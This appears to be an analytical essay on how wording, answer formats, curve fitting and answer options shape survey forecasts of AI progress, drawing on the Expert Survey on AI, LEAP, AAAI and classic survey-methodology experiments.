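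### Thinking about particular jobs first

The two versions also differ in the questions that come before them. Respondents who got the occupations version first estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, estimated a date for it, and finally gave a date for all occupations. The tasks version has no such preliminary questions.

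This could matter a lot, because a milestone that includes every job is reached only when the last job can be automated. Suppose a respondent gives each of five difficult jobs a 50% chance of being automatable by 2050. The chance that all five will be automatable by then is about 3% (0.5⁵) if the outcomes are independent, and 50% if they all depend on the same breakthrough. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between. A respondent who pictures one typical hard job may answer 50%, while one who has just considered several is more likely to notice that the answer should be lower.

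The warm-up may therefore correct a mistake instead of causing one, in which case the occupations date is the more considered of the two. But asking people to name the job that will be automated last directs their attention to obstacles, and they might have given an earlier date if asked instead to name the jobs that will be automated first.

### Which explanations have been tested?

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, and they report no experiment that separates the possible causes. Some of their other results, however, make two of those causes less likely.

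One possible explanation is that respondents expected a catastrophe. Only the tasks version asked them to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so someone who feared a great war might have put full automation later. But a straight line between the 10% and 50% points gives high-level machine intelligence about a 30% chance by 2037, when full automation had only 10%. For disruption alone to explain this gap, respondents would have to see about a two in three chance that something would stop AI research within 14 years. If it stopped permanently, the chance of full automation would also never reach 50%.

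Another suggestion is that people think of jobs, but not tasks, as including physical work. In that case, we would expect many respondents to name manual jobs as the last to be automated. The most common category was instead computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts and media (39). Surgeons and nurses do work with their hands, so physical skill may explain some of the gap. But researchers mostly seem to have thought that jobs like their own would last longest. (They had just answered a question about AI researchers, which may have put the idea in their heads.)

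A third possibility is that some respondents took full automation to mean that employers had actually replaced their workers, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. Grace and colleagues suspected this after trying out the questions on people. It is plausible, since "automation of labour" suggests layoffs more than "machine intelligence" does. Nobody has measured how many respondents made this mistake.

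The two remaining explanations are that jobs are more than tasks and that thinking through particular jobs first changes people's answers. Both fit the results, and a simple experiment could distinguish them by asking a random half of the people who get the tasks version about the same jobs first. If their date moved most of the way from 2047 towards 2116, the job questions would be the main cause. If it stayed near 2047, the cause would have to be something in the definitions or instructions.

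Until someone does this, it is hard to say which date better represents what AI researchers believe. Other forecasts are closer to the tasks date of 2047. Grace and colleagues list a median of 2043 from the forecasting group Samotsvety and a 2023 median of 2039 from the forecasting site Metaculus. The Metaculus median had fallen to 2031 by 2025. These forecasts support the tasks date only weakly, because a forecast of one general milestone can share whatever weakness the tasks version has.

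### One label, several milestones

Surveys have defined "high-level machine intelligence" in quite different ways. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey, it meant a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as ...". The Expert Survey's definition says "every task" rather than "most human professions", and "better and more cheaply" rather than "at least as well". In the GovAI survey of the American public, the term meant machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person.

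The difference between "most" and "every" could amount to decades. A machine that handled 60% of professions would meet Müller and Bostrom's milestone, but the Expert Survey's milestone would also require the other 40%, which would probably include the hardest ones.

The phrase "a typical human" is also ambiguous. A typical human can't remove an appendix or fly an airliner, so under a literal reading a machine could meet the standard for these professions while being useless at them. Most respondents presumably took the phrase to mean a typical member of the profession, but the questionnaire doesn't specify this. If answers from these surveys are plotted on one chart to show how expectations have changed, some of the apparent change will come from changes in the definition.

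### When the question leaves AGI undefined

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research and received 475 responses, about 20% of them from students. Of the respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. The result that attracted the most attention was that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

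The published result doesn't include a definition of AGI, and respondents seem to have been free to use their own. Two researchers who expect the same systems from further scaling could therefore give opposite answers if only one of them would call those systems AGI.

We can also infer little from the 76% about when AGI will arrive. It can include people who think AGI is a century away, people who expect it by 2030 from a new method, and people who think the idea is confused. "Scaling up" is vague too. Some respondents may have pictured the same models with more data and computing power, while others may have included new ways of training them.

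Press coverage changed the wording again. The headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* replaces "current AI approaches" with "language models". The narrower claim follows from the original, since someone who doubts that any current approach will scale to AGI must also doubt that language models will. But readers of the headline could easily conclude that researchers had hopes for another existing method, when the respondents doubted all of them.

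Some researchers may not recognise the abbreviation "AGI". In *My hobby* (2026), Leo Gao describes walking around NeurIPS in late 2024 and asking strangers what it stands for. Of the 38 people who answered, 24 (63%) knew. Wrong guesses included "artificial generative intelligence" and "Amazon general intelligence". Even if these 38 were a random sample of attendees, the true share could be anywhere from just under half to more than three quarters. Gao repeated the test with 115 people at NeurIPS in 2025, but the text of the post doesn't give the percentage who knew.

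People can also know what the letters stand for but have only a vague idea of what would count, or not know the letters but understand the idea well under another name. Still, the Expert Survey recruits from NeurIPS, among other conferences, so Gao's result supports that survey's decision to describe its milestones in full.

More familiar words are not necessarily clearer. *Research Community Perspectives on “Intelligence” and Large Language Models* (2025) reports a survey of 303 researchers in fields from machine learning to neuroscience. They agreed most on generalisation, adaptability and reasoning as criteria of intelligence, and only 29% considered current language systems intelligent. Agreement on the criteria doesn't settle whether a system is intelligent, because none of them comes with a threshold. Most people would accept that a chatbot can adapt to some extent, but they can still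 disagree about whether that is enough.

Just 16.2% of the researchers regarded developing intelligent systems as a goal of their research, and this group was more likely to call today's systems intelligent. They may have chosen the goal because they thought the field was making progress toward it, or they may see more intelligence in current systems because they want to build it.

### Has AGI arrived?

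In 2026, people who followed AI closely disagreed about whether AGI already existed. Much of this disagreement was about the standard, which is easiest to see with a single system. Imagine one that writes software, proves theorems and drafts contracts better than almost any professional, and does so more cheaply. It has no body and remembers nothing from one session to the next. The standards discussed so far give different verdicts on it:

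| Standard | What decides the matter | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas of Google | General use of language | AGI, like much weaker models before it |
| Müller and Bostrom | "Most human professions" | Depends on how many professions need a body or a lasting memory |
| LEAP | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Not AGI if even one of them depends on lasting memory |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten mental abilities | Not AGI: at most 90%, with zero for storing memories |
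| Expert Survey | "Every task" | Far from it, since many tasks are physical |

Someone who says AGI is here and someone who says it is decades away could both be describing this system correctly. Asking them what the system can and can't do would be more informative than asking a yes-or-no question.

Better definitions would settle only part of the dispute. Two people who fully accept LEAP's standard could still disagree about whether AI has met it, because nobody has compared an AI system with strong professionals in every office job, and people differ in how much they trust test scores to predict performance in real work.

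Some critics want to drop the term AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that talk of AGI has mired the field in controversy instead of helping researchers agree on goals. The linguist Emily Bender goes further in a December 2025 podcast, where she and Hanna object to the idea behind the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues, that today's AI and human cognition lie on one scale with a measurable distance between them. Bender also complains that the score's standard for human level, a "well-educated adult", is undefined.

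This is a serious objection to any question about how far AI has come. It has less force against the Expert Survey's milestones, which concern the quality and cost of work. You can test whether a machine translates contracts better and more cheaply than a translator without believing that intelligence is a quantity. But if a survey asks only whether AGI has arrived, yes or no, people who reject the question, as Bender does, will probably choose "no" and be counted with people who think AGI is possible but some way off.

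### Swapping one word for another

Changing a single term can affect what people think a question is about. In the GovAI experiment with "AI", "automation", "machine learning" and "robotics", the term changed which applications people thought used the technology. The experiment didn't measure how advanced people think the technology is, so we can't use it to estimate how many points a poll on AI's abilities would move if it asked about "robots" instead.

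Gao, who also ran the small polls on whether superhuman AI will ever be possible, tried two wordings of a question about whether to build it. Only 6% thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea, and 75% thought it was a bad idea. When the question was about AI that recursively improves itself, 12% thought it was a good idea and 69% a bad one. The share who took neither side was 19% both times, so the net shift was six percentage points from "bad" to "good".

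Many people who worry about superintelligence expect it to come about through self-improvement, so the second question should alarm them nearly as much as the first. Respondents who hadn't thought about this may have imagined something like software that updates itself. The word "superintelligent" also makes the comparison with humans explicit, while "improving" sounds like a good thing.

The six-point difference may be partly due to chance, which alone could produce a gap of three and a half to nearly six points in polls as small as Gao's. The post also doesn't say whether Gao assigned people to the two wordings at random.

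Guesses about which word affected the answers can easily be wrong, as another of Gao's questions shows. When asked about a world where everyone could work on whatever they liked and robots did the rest, 51% of respondents said it would be better than ours. Gao had expected at least 80% and suspected that the robots had made people think of lost jobs. In a new version, magic instead of robots supplied everything people needed, and support fell to 38%. In a third version, which made everyone's income ten times higher after inflation, support was 39%. The versions also differed in other ways, but removing the robots didn't raise support.

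Comparisons between separate polls are even harder to interpret. Grace and colleagues looked at several 2023 surveys on AI and jobs and suggested that milder wording attracts more agreement. The mildest and most extreme wordings fit this pattern, since 75% in a Gallup poll expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while 47% of the Expert Survey's respondents were substantially or extremely concerned that near-full automation would leave most people economically powerless. The two wordings in between do not fit, since "mass unemployment" worried 68% in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, but the milder "replacement of jobs" worried only 50% in a YouGov poll. The surveys had different samples, and Gallup asked about expectations while the others asked about concerns, so wording is only one of several possible reasons for the differences.

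The Expert Survey's random assignment gives cleaner evidence, and some of its wording changes made no detectable difference. In 2023, one question asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and half the respondents saw an extra example of that research, about reducing bias. Answers to the two versions differed by 0.03 standard deviations among 1,329 people, which could easily be chance.

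Narrowing the question had a larger effect, and in the wrong direction. One random group gave the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Another gave the probability that this would happen because humans were unable to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause such a disaster, so the second probability should be no higher than the first. Yet the median was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances in general, and the means were 19.4% and 16.2%. With 661 and 1,321 respondents, the difference between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The 2022 survey had found the same pattern in smaller groups. Describing how the disaster would happen may have made it seem more likely by making it easier to imagine. No respondent saw both questions, and most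 would probably have noticed the inconsistency if they had.

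## Do people answer differently when asked for a year, a percentage or odds?

Researchers give later dates for the same milestone when a survey asks them for percentages instead of years. In the 2023 Expert Survey, answers from the people who named years implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, while answers from those who gave percentages implied a 50% chance by 2057. Grace and colleagues gave the two groups equal weight, which produced the published date of 2047.

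### One belief in two formats

Suppose a researcher thinks machines have an even chance of reaching the milestone within 20 years, an even chance of reaching it in the next 20 years if they haven't by then, and so on. The researcher's probability that the milestone arrives within *t* years is

F(*t*) = 1 − 0.5^(*t*/20)

In the fixed-years format, the survey supplies 10, 20 and 40 years, and this researcher answers with probabilities of 29%, 50% and 75%. In the fixed-probabilities format, it supplies 10%, 50% and 90%, and the same researcher answers 3, 20 and 66 years. All of these points lie on one curve, which an analyst could reconstruct equally well from either set of answers.

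The two formats should also agree for a group whose members disagree. If half the group thinks the chance reaches 50% within 40 years, the median answer to "in how many years?" is 40, and the median answer to "how likely within 40 years?" is 50%. We can therefore compare the raw answers of two randomly chosen groups without fitting curves.

### What the expert surveys found

AI Impacts published the raw medians for 2016. In several cases, the number of years that one half of the respondents named was also a number that the survey supplied to the other half:

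| Machines can do | Years ahead | Chance, from people who named years | Chance, from people who gave percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driving | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driving | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Retail sales | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Surgery | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| Surgery | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| AI research | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| Every occupation | 50 | 10% | 3% |
| Every task | 40 | 50% | 30% |

(The last row uses 40 years because of a typing mistake in 2016, which later rounds kept so that the results would stay comparable.)

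The people who gave percentages were less confident in seven of the eight rows and equally confident in the other. The gap is widest for AI research, where they gave automation within 50 years a 10% chance and the other half of respondents gave it a 50% chance.

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) estimated how question format affected forecasts of high-level machine intelligence, adjusting for gender, region, seniority and citations. Their regression implies that asking respondents to name years brought their 50% dates about 29% closer (95% confidence interval 1% to 49%). *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) objected that no statistical analysis supported a difference between the formats. The 2017 regression does support one, though it is only just significant at the 5% level (p = 0.044).

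Later surveys removed most of the remaining doubt. A 2019 survey by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found the effect again, and so did the next two rounds of the Expert Survey. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, gives the figures for 2022:

| Years until a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
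| People who named years | 29 | 17 |
| People who gave percentages | 46 | 34 |
| Combined | 37 | 24 |

Both groups' forecasts fell by 12 years between the two rounds. The format affects how far away the milestone seems, but either format would have shown that researchers had come to expect much faster progress. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined forecast from the year before.

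Comparisons between different surveys are less reliable. Most surveys before 2016 asked only for years, so if a chart shows one of them beside the combined Expert Survey result for 2022, about eight years of any apparent delay (37 minus 29) come from the change of format.

The effect also appeared among people who aren't AI researchers. While preparing the 2016 survey, AI Impacts tried the questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. According to AI Impacts' *Chance date bias*, their answers differed in the same direction as the researchers' answers.

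### Why might the formats differ?

Nobody has established the cause. One possibility is that the fixed-probabilities format makes it hard to express doubt that the milestone will ever arrive. A researcher who sees a 30% chance that it never will has no year to give for 90% and should answer "never", but few people wrote that. With each "never" counted as 100 million years, the average answer for a 50% chance of full automation was 784,000 years, so only about three of the nearly 400 people in that half can have given it. Other doubters may have typed a distant year instead, which would make the group look more confident than it was.

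LEAP's question about AGI avoids this problem by separating whether AGI will arrive from when. But doubts about whether a task will ever be automated can't easily explain the results for truck driving, because hardly anyone in 2016 thought machines would never be able to drive trucks.

People who give percentages may also avoid numbers close to 100%. This would explain why they gave truck driving a 75% chance within 20 years when the others' answers implied 90%. If this were the only reason for the difference, they should also avoid numbers close to zero, and their probabilities for the near future should be too high. But they gave surgery a 5% chance within ten years, half of what the others' answers implied.

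A third explanation is that many respondents don't have a single probability in mind. Someone might feel that the chance within 20 years is anywhere between 20% and 60%. If asked for a percentage, they might give a cautious 30%. If asked when the chance reaches 50%, they might name the first year for which 50% seems defensible, which is 20 years away. This fits the fact that the formats agree best on truck driving, a familiar problem in 2016, and worst on AI research. But the explanation holds only if people are cautious about percentages and not about years, and no survey has checked that. The numbers printed in the question may also influence the answers, as anchoring would predict.

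It is also unclear which format gives better forecasts. Grace and colleagues said so in 2017 and again after the 2023 survey, and they weighted the formats equally because they had no reason to prefer one.

*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,147 people forecast shorter-term quantities, such as the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble. In one format, people divided 100% among five ranges of values. In the other, they named the values that matched five probabilities, from 5% to 95%. Participants used both formats at different times, and the researchers checked whether those who forecast well in the first survey also did so in the fifth. The correlation between the two scores was 0.58 when people named values and 0.26 when they gave probabilities.

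Naming values is therefore the better format for finding out who is good at forecasting. This doesn't prove that it produces more accurate forecasts, and part of its advantage may come from the scoring, since the researchers used a different rule for each format. Naming values also confused some participants, who gave lower values for higher probabilities.

Zhu and several colleagues work with the Forecasting Research Institute, but the institute doesn't seem to have published a similar test using LEAP's questions about AI.

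### From three answers to a headline date

Before averaging the forecasts year by year, AI Impacts turns each person's three answers into a smooth curve. It uses the gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves with two adjustable numbers, one for the shape and one for the timescale. For each person, the analysts choose the curve that makes this sum as small as possible:

(*p*₁ − F(*t*₁))² + (*p*₂ − F(*t*₂))² + (*p*₃ − F(*t*₃))²

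Here *p*₁ is the probability at the person's first point, *t*₁ is the number of years, and F(*t*₁) is the curve's height at *t*₁.

Many people's answers fit a gamma curve well. In 2023, the median respondent who named years gave 5, 20 and 50 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. One gamma curve has probabilities of 10%, 50% and 88% at those times.

Other answers fit badly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't usually pass through three points. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that the method often matches two points and ignores the third. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. The formula treats this as a small error because 0.9 and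 0.9998 are only about 0.1 apart.

Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points, and the combined result barely changed. Using other families of curves or another measure of error also made little difference. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and the bad ones apparently didn't shift the average much in any one direction.

The part of the curve beyond the last answer deserves more suspicion. The people who gave percentages for full automation of labour were asked about 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Their average probability for 50 years was 25% and their median was 10%, so their combined curve reaches 50% only after the period the questions covered. The people who named years gave a median of 70 years for a 50% chance, while the published forecast, which combines both groups, is 93 years.

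The problem gets worse for later dates. On the average curve, the chance of full automation doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Yet among respondents who named a year for a 90% chance, the median answer was 100 years, or 2123.

### Mean or median?

If three researchers give a milestone a 5%, a 20% and a 95% chance of arriving by 2050, their mean is 40% and their median is 20%. The mean is the chance you would assign if you picked one of the three at random and trusted them completely. The median is the middle researcher's estimate, and it would still be 20% if the most confident researcher said 60% instead of 95%.

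Suppose the same three give 30%, 85% and 99% for 2080. The mean is 71% and the median is 85%. Between 2050 and 2080 the mean rises by 31 points and the median by 65, so a chart of the median makes the group look much surer about when the milestone will arrive than a chart of the mean does. Adamczewski found that the median starts below the mean and later overtakes it for all six milestones examined.

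Some forecasters prefer to average odds, by multiplying all n people's odds together and taking the nth root. For the three researchers' forecasts for 2050, this gives 39%, almost the same as the mean. But if the most confident researcher says 99.9% instead of 95%, the result rises to 70%, while the mean rises only to 42%. If that researcher says 100%, the result is 100% whatever the other two say. Many respondents to the Expert Survey answered 0% or 100%, so Adamczewski couldn't use this method without first replacing those answers. The choice of replacement would largely have determined the result.

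Averaging the years that people name is no better, as the mean of 784,000 years shows.

Adamczewski chose the median, but with "very low" confidence that it was an improvement. Its main advantage is that the median of the years and the median of the probabilities give the same curve. Its weakness is that a few people can swing it when opinion is split, as it is on full automation by 2080 or 2100, where the fitted curves cluster near 0% and near 100%. If 51 people in a group of 100 say 5% and 49 say 95%, the median is 5%. If two of the 51 switch to 95%, the median becomes 95%, while the mean moves only from 49% to 51%. I would trust the mean more in such a case, because the median alone doesn't show how close the split was.

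### Combining tasks and occupations

Adamczewski also combined the answers about every task with those about every occupation, which the survey's organisers had always reported separately:

| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

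(The survey's own paper has 2116, not 2110, for the 50% chance in the second row.)

The combined 50% date is 26 years later than the well-known 2047. Adamczewski's flexible curves and median give much the same 50% dates as the original method when applied to each question separately, so nearly all of the difference comes from including the occupations. The switch to the median matters more for the other dates. The combined 80% date is earlier than the one for tasks alone, even though half of the answers are now about a milestone that people expect much later.

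The argument for combining the tasks and occupations dates is that readers will remember only one number and, given both, will choose the earlier one. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Of the seven that reported either date, six gave only the earlier one, for tasks, and one gave both.

However, the 2073 date depends on how much weight each question gets. More than twice as many people answered about tasks, and Adamczewski resampled the occupations answers to make the two count equally. Equal weighting is reasonable, but it isn't based on evidence that the two questions measure the researchers' beliefs equally well. If respondents misread one question, half of the combined result comes from the misreading. The organisers' own dates have a similar weakness, though, because they combine two formats whose answers differ by a factor of two.

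A single date hides how much the answers vary, whichever method produced it. In Adamczewski's combined results, the middle half of respondents ranged from a 1% to a 60% chance of automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. Dillon Grannis, commenting on *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* in January 2025, thought that people who were 100% sure of automation by 2103 could hardly be experts. Some respondents did answer 100% to the questions they saw, but none were asked about 2103. The figures for that year come from curves fitted to their answers, and many of these curves come so close to 100% in later years that they round to it. Some of the apparent certainty may therefore be a product of the curve fitting.

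Adamczewski recommends giving two dates instead of one, by saying that researchers think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103. This is better than giving only 2073, although individual answers span an even wider range.

### Percentages and odds

The largest effect of answer format in this field is on estimates of a rare event, human extinction, not on ratings of the stage of AI. Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues reported it in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), their paper on a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. They also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%.

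In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including the 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and the 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. They then filled in the missing number in "1 in X". The median for extinction by 2100 fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000.

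The experiment changed the answer format and added examples at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the odds format. The examples may have reminded people how unlikely some events are, or just made them think of very large numbers. The scale may also have mattered by itself, because someone who wants to say "extremely unlikely" in whole percentages can only choose 0% or 1%, but can add as many zeros as they like to "1 in X". A better test would randomly assign people to four groups and ask for either percentages or odds, with or without the examples.

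Grace and colleagues mention the experiment as a warning about their own survey, in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar disaster. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gives several reasons to doubt that researchers who say 5% mean something far smaller:

- A person who really believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5.
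- Many researchers answered 10% or 50%. It would be odd if they meant those numbers literally while the people who said 5% meant almost nothing.
- Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI gave similar or slightly higher numbers than the rest. If examples of rare events reliably lowered people's estimates, those who had thought longest should have come across some and given lower ones.
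- Grace knew of only one study with this result. Even if others found it too, the answers in odds would not necessarily be the more reliable ones.

The first two reasons are weaker than they look because they assume that people have a definite belief and distort it when they write it down. The college graduates' median was also 5%, yet many of them went on to give odds in the millions. They may have had no definite belief and worked out a new answer for each scale. The third reason is better evidence, though Grace and colleagues acknowledge that people may think about AI more because they worry about it.

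Experts may also have firmer views than the graduates did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed the minds of the tournament's specialists or superforecasters, despite incentives to share their best arguments. But people who resist an argument can still give a different number on a different scale. Repeating the odds experiment with AI researchers or superforecasters would test this more directly, but nobody seems to have done so.

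In ratings of AI progress, the effect could matter mainly for very small probabilities. In 2016, the median researcher who gave percentages put the chance of full automation within 20 years at 0.01%. By 2023 the median was 200 times as high, at 2%, but the date by which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance had moved by only 22 years. Answers near zero can change by a large factor without much effect on that date. A respondent who thinks a milestone is as likely as not by 2047 would write "50%" on one scale and "1 in 2" on the other, so the scale has far less room to change the answer.

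## What do the answer options and reference points do to the answer?

People use the answer options to work out what a question means and what a normal answer would be. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz spent years showing this with questions about everyday life. Similar experiments with questions about AI progress are rare, so we can often tell that the options could have affected the answers, but not by how much.

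### Numbers next to the labels

In July 1988, interviewers asked 1,032 German adults how successful they had been in life. They answered on an eleven-step ladder from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". The steps were numbered 0 to 10 for about half of them, chosen at random, and −5 to 5 for the rest. Schwarz, Knäuper and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales*, report that 34% of people with the 0-to-10 ladder chose the middle step or a lower one, compared with 13% of people with the −5-to-5 ladder. When the steps on both ladders are counted from 0 to 10, the average answer was 6.4 on the first ladder and 7.3 on the second.

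They argue that people took "not at all successful" to mean a lack of notable successes when it was labelled 0, but outright failure when it was labelled −5. Some people may also have been too embarrassed to give themselves a negative number. Embarrassment should matter less when students rate their parents' success, but the −5-to-5 scale produced higher ratings there too (8.1 against 7.0). In a third experiment, students read another person's answer about satisfaction with their health and guessed how often that person had seen a doctor in the past month. The average guess was 2.2 visits when the answer was −4, and 1.0 when it was 1, the equivalent point on the 0-to-10 scale.

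Negative numbers on a scale sometimes push answers down rather than up. Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025), in *Between two minds*, analysed a similar experiment in which about 3,300 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain rated the effects of climate change from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". On the question about people worldwide, 82% chose one of the five lowest steps on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with 71% on a scale from 0 to 10. Respondents may have used the minus signs to show how serious they thought the problem was.

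A poll on AI could run into the same problem. Suppose a pollster asks people to rate AI's abilities from "very poor" to "excellent". A respondent who thinks AI is half as good as a professional might choose 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. On a scale from −5 to 5, the same respondent might take 0 to mean "as good as a professional" and choose −2, which is equivalent to 3 on the first scale. But the climate results show that correcting for this by guesswork would be risky.

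### The range of the options

Lists of amounts have a similar effect. In a 1985 experiment that Schwarz describes in *Measurement*, Germans reported how much television they watched each day. One group's options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than 2½ hours", and 16.2% chose more than 2½ hours. The other group's options ran from "up to 2½ hours" to "more than 4 hours", and 37.5% chose an option above 2½ hours. People apparently assumed that the middle of the list described a typical viewer and chose their answers by comparing themselves with that viewer.

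Toepoel, Vis and colleagues (2006), in *Design of Web Questionnaires*, repeated the experiment with a Dutch online panel and added a third group that typed in a number without seeing any options. The share reporting more than 2½ hours was 22.0% with the low list, 53.6% with the high list and 52.1% with no list. The low list therefore seems to have distorted the answers far more than the high one, which comparing the two lists alone would not have shown. For days spent on holiday, which people remember better, neither list gave results significantly different from those with no list.

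People seem to rely more on the list of answer options when they know less about the subject. Schwarz and Bienias (1987), in *What mediates the impact of response alternatives on behavioral reports?*, asked American students about weekly television viewing. The share reporting more than ten hours for themselves was 12% with a low list and 44% with a high one. When students estimated the viewing of a typical student instead, the shares were 13% and 71%. Each group had only about 24 students, so the larger gap for the typical student could be due to chance, but it fits the results for holidays. People forecasting when AI will match human experts have no memory of the event to draw on, so their answers should be at least as open to influence as guesses about other people's television viewing.

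The same list can also affect two groups differently, which complicates comparisons between experts and the public. In an experiment on red meat that Schwarz (2003), in *Self-Reports in Consumer Research*, describes, the two age groups even changed places:

| Reported eating red meat at least 10 times a month | Low list | High list |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 29–40 | 24% | 43% |
| Ages 60–90 | 19% | 63% |

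A researcher who used only the low list would have concluded that younger people ate red meat slightly more often than older people, while one who used only the high list would have concluded that older people ate it much more often. On headaches, by contrast, the list barely changed the older group's answers but changed the younger group's a lot, perhaps because older people keep closer track of their health. If AI researchers have firmer views about AI than the public does, the options may affect the public's answers more. Part of a gap between researchers and the public could then come from the options, even when everyone sees the same question.

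### A poll with 2050 in the middle

In late 2025, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people follow AI closely, ran *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*. One poll asked by what year AI would be able to do the "intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do". Voters chose one of 21 positions on a line. The first five were the years 2026 to 2030, after which the gaps between years widened. The middle position was 2050, and the last four were 2200, 2300, "later" and "never".

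The median answer was 2035, the seventh of 21 positions. The layout could have pushed answers earlier or later. Voters who took the middle of the line as a typical view would have moved towards 2050, which is later than most of them said. But seven of the positions covered the next ten years, which may have suggested to some voters that most people expected AGI soon. Clicking at random would give a median of 2050, whereas picking random years between 2026 and 2300 would give a median of 2163.

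Some voters probably had little to go on besides where a position fell on the line. One said that thinking about the next twenty years was hard enough, let alone 275. To illustrate, this voter picked two years with a random number generator, 2158 and 2083, and saw no way to tell which was the better forecast. Another complained that the line didn't show which year each position stood for, so voters had to consult a separate list. Anyone who didn't check the list could judge a position only by how far along the line it was.

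The poll's author compared the results with a 2023 survey of LessWrong, a related forum. That survey's median was 2030 for AGI, earlier than in the poll, and 2040 for the "singularity", a point of explosive change, slightly later than the poll's 2038.5. But the respondents and survey dates differed, so the comparison doesn't show how the poll's layout affected the answers. The author could have tested this by showing a random half of the voters a line with 2100 in the middle, or an empty box.

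### Three scenarios for 2030

One question in LEAP's first survey, in summer 2025, had only three options, which were slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Panelists read a description of each, much like those Karger and colleagues later used in their study of the economy. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of day-long freelance software jobs, write literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and book a family holiday. It can make a three-minute song that listeners rate as highly as one from a major record label. Its novels still need heavy rewriting, and nearly all scientific breakthroughs come from laboratories that people run. Robots in some modern homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help.

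In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms every human software engineer and develops cures for cancer on its own. The moderate scenario lies in between. The experts' average answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that even the slow scenario assumes a great deal of progress, and that panelists could not choose "none of these". Bouchard exaggerated in calling the slow scenario "either nearly AGI or AGI outright", since an AI system that can't write a coherent novel or make scientific breakthroughs would fall well short of the standard for AGI that LEAP later adopted. But the objection about the missing option doesn't depend on that description.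 If even the slowest option describes substantial progress, panelists may conclude that the organisers consider anything less unrealistic, and raise their own expectations.

The OECD's scenarios for 2030, which appear in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), start with a lower option than LEAP's, "Progress stalls", in which AI's abilities remain largely unchanged. Bouchard would have preferred something like this as LEAP's slow scenario.

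As further evidence, Bouchard noted that forecasters on Metaculus did not expect household robots until mid-2032, while LEAP's slow scenario has them by the end of 2030. The comparison is loose because the Metaculus question was about a "reliable and general" robot, but LEAP's robots need a consistent environment and some human guidance.

One of the LEAP report's authors replied under Bouchard's post that panelists had to choose the "best matching" scenario, so the slow option also covered anything slower. The author said that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse. They added that this question was never meant to measure extreme possibilities, and that other LEAP questions, such as the one using the Technological Richter Scale, cover a wider range of outcomes.

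The words "best matching" give someone who expects AI to stall an option to choose. But as Bouchard replied, they don't prevent anchoring, because panelists still see the same three descriptions. They also make the 28% harder to interpret, since it includes everything from a complete standstill to progress roughly halfway between the slow and moderate scenarios. The middle option received almost half of the total. We would expect this if panelists took the middle as typical, but also if they simply believed moderate progress was most likely.

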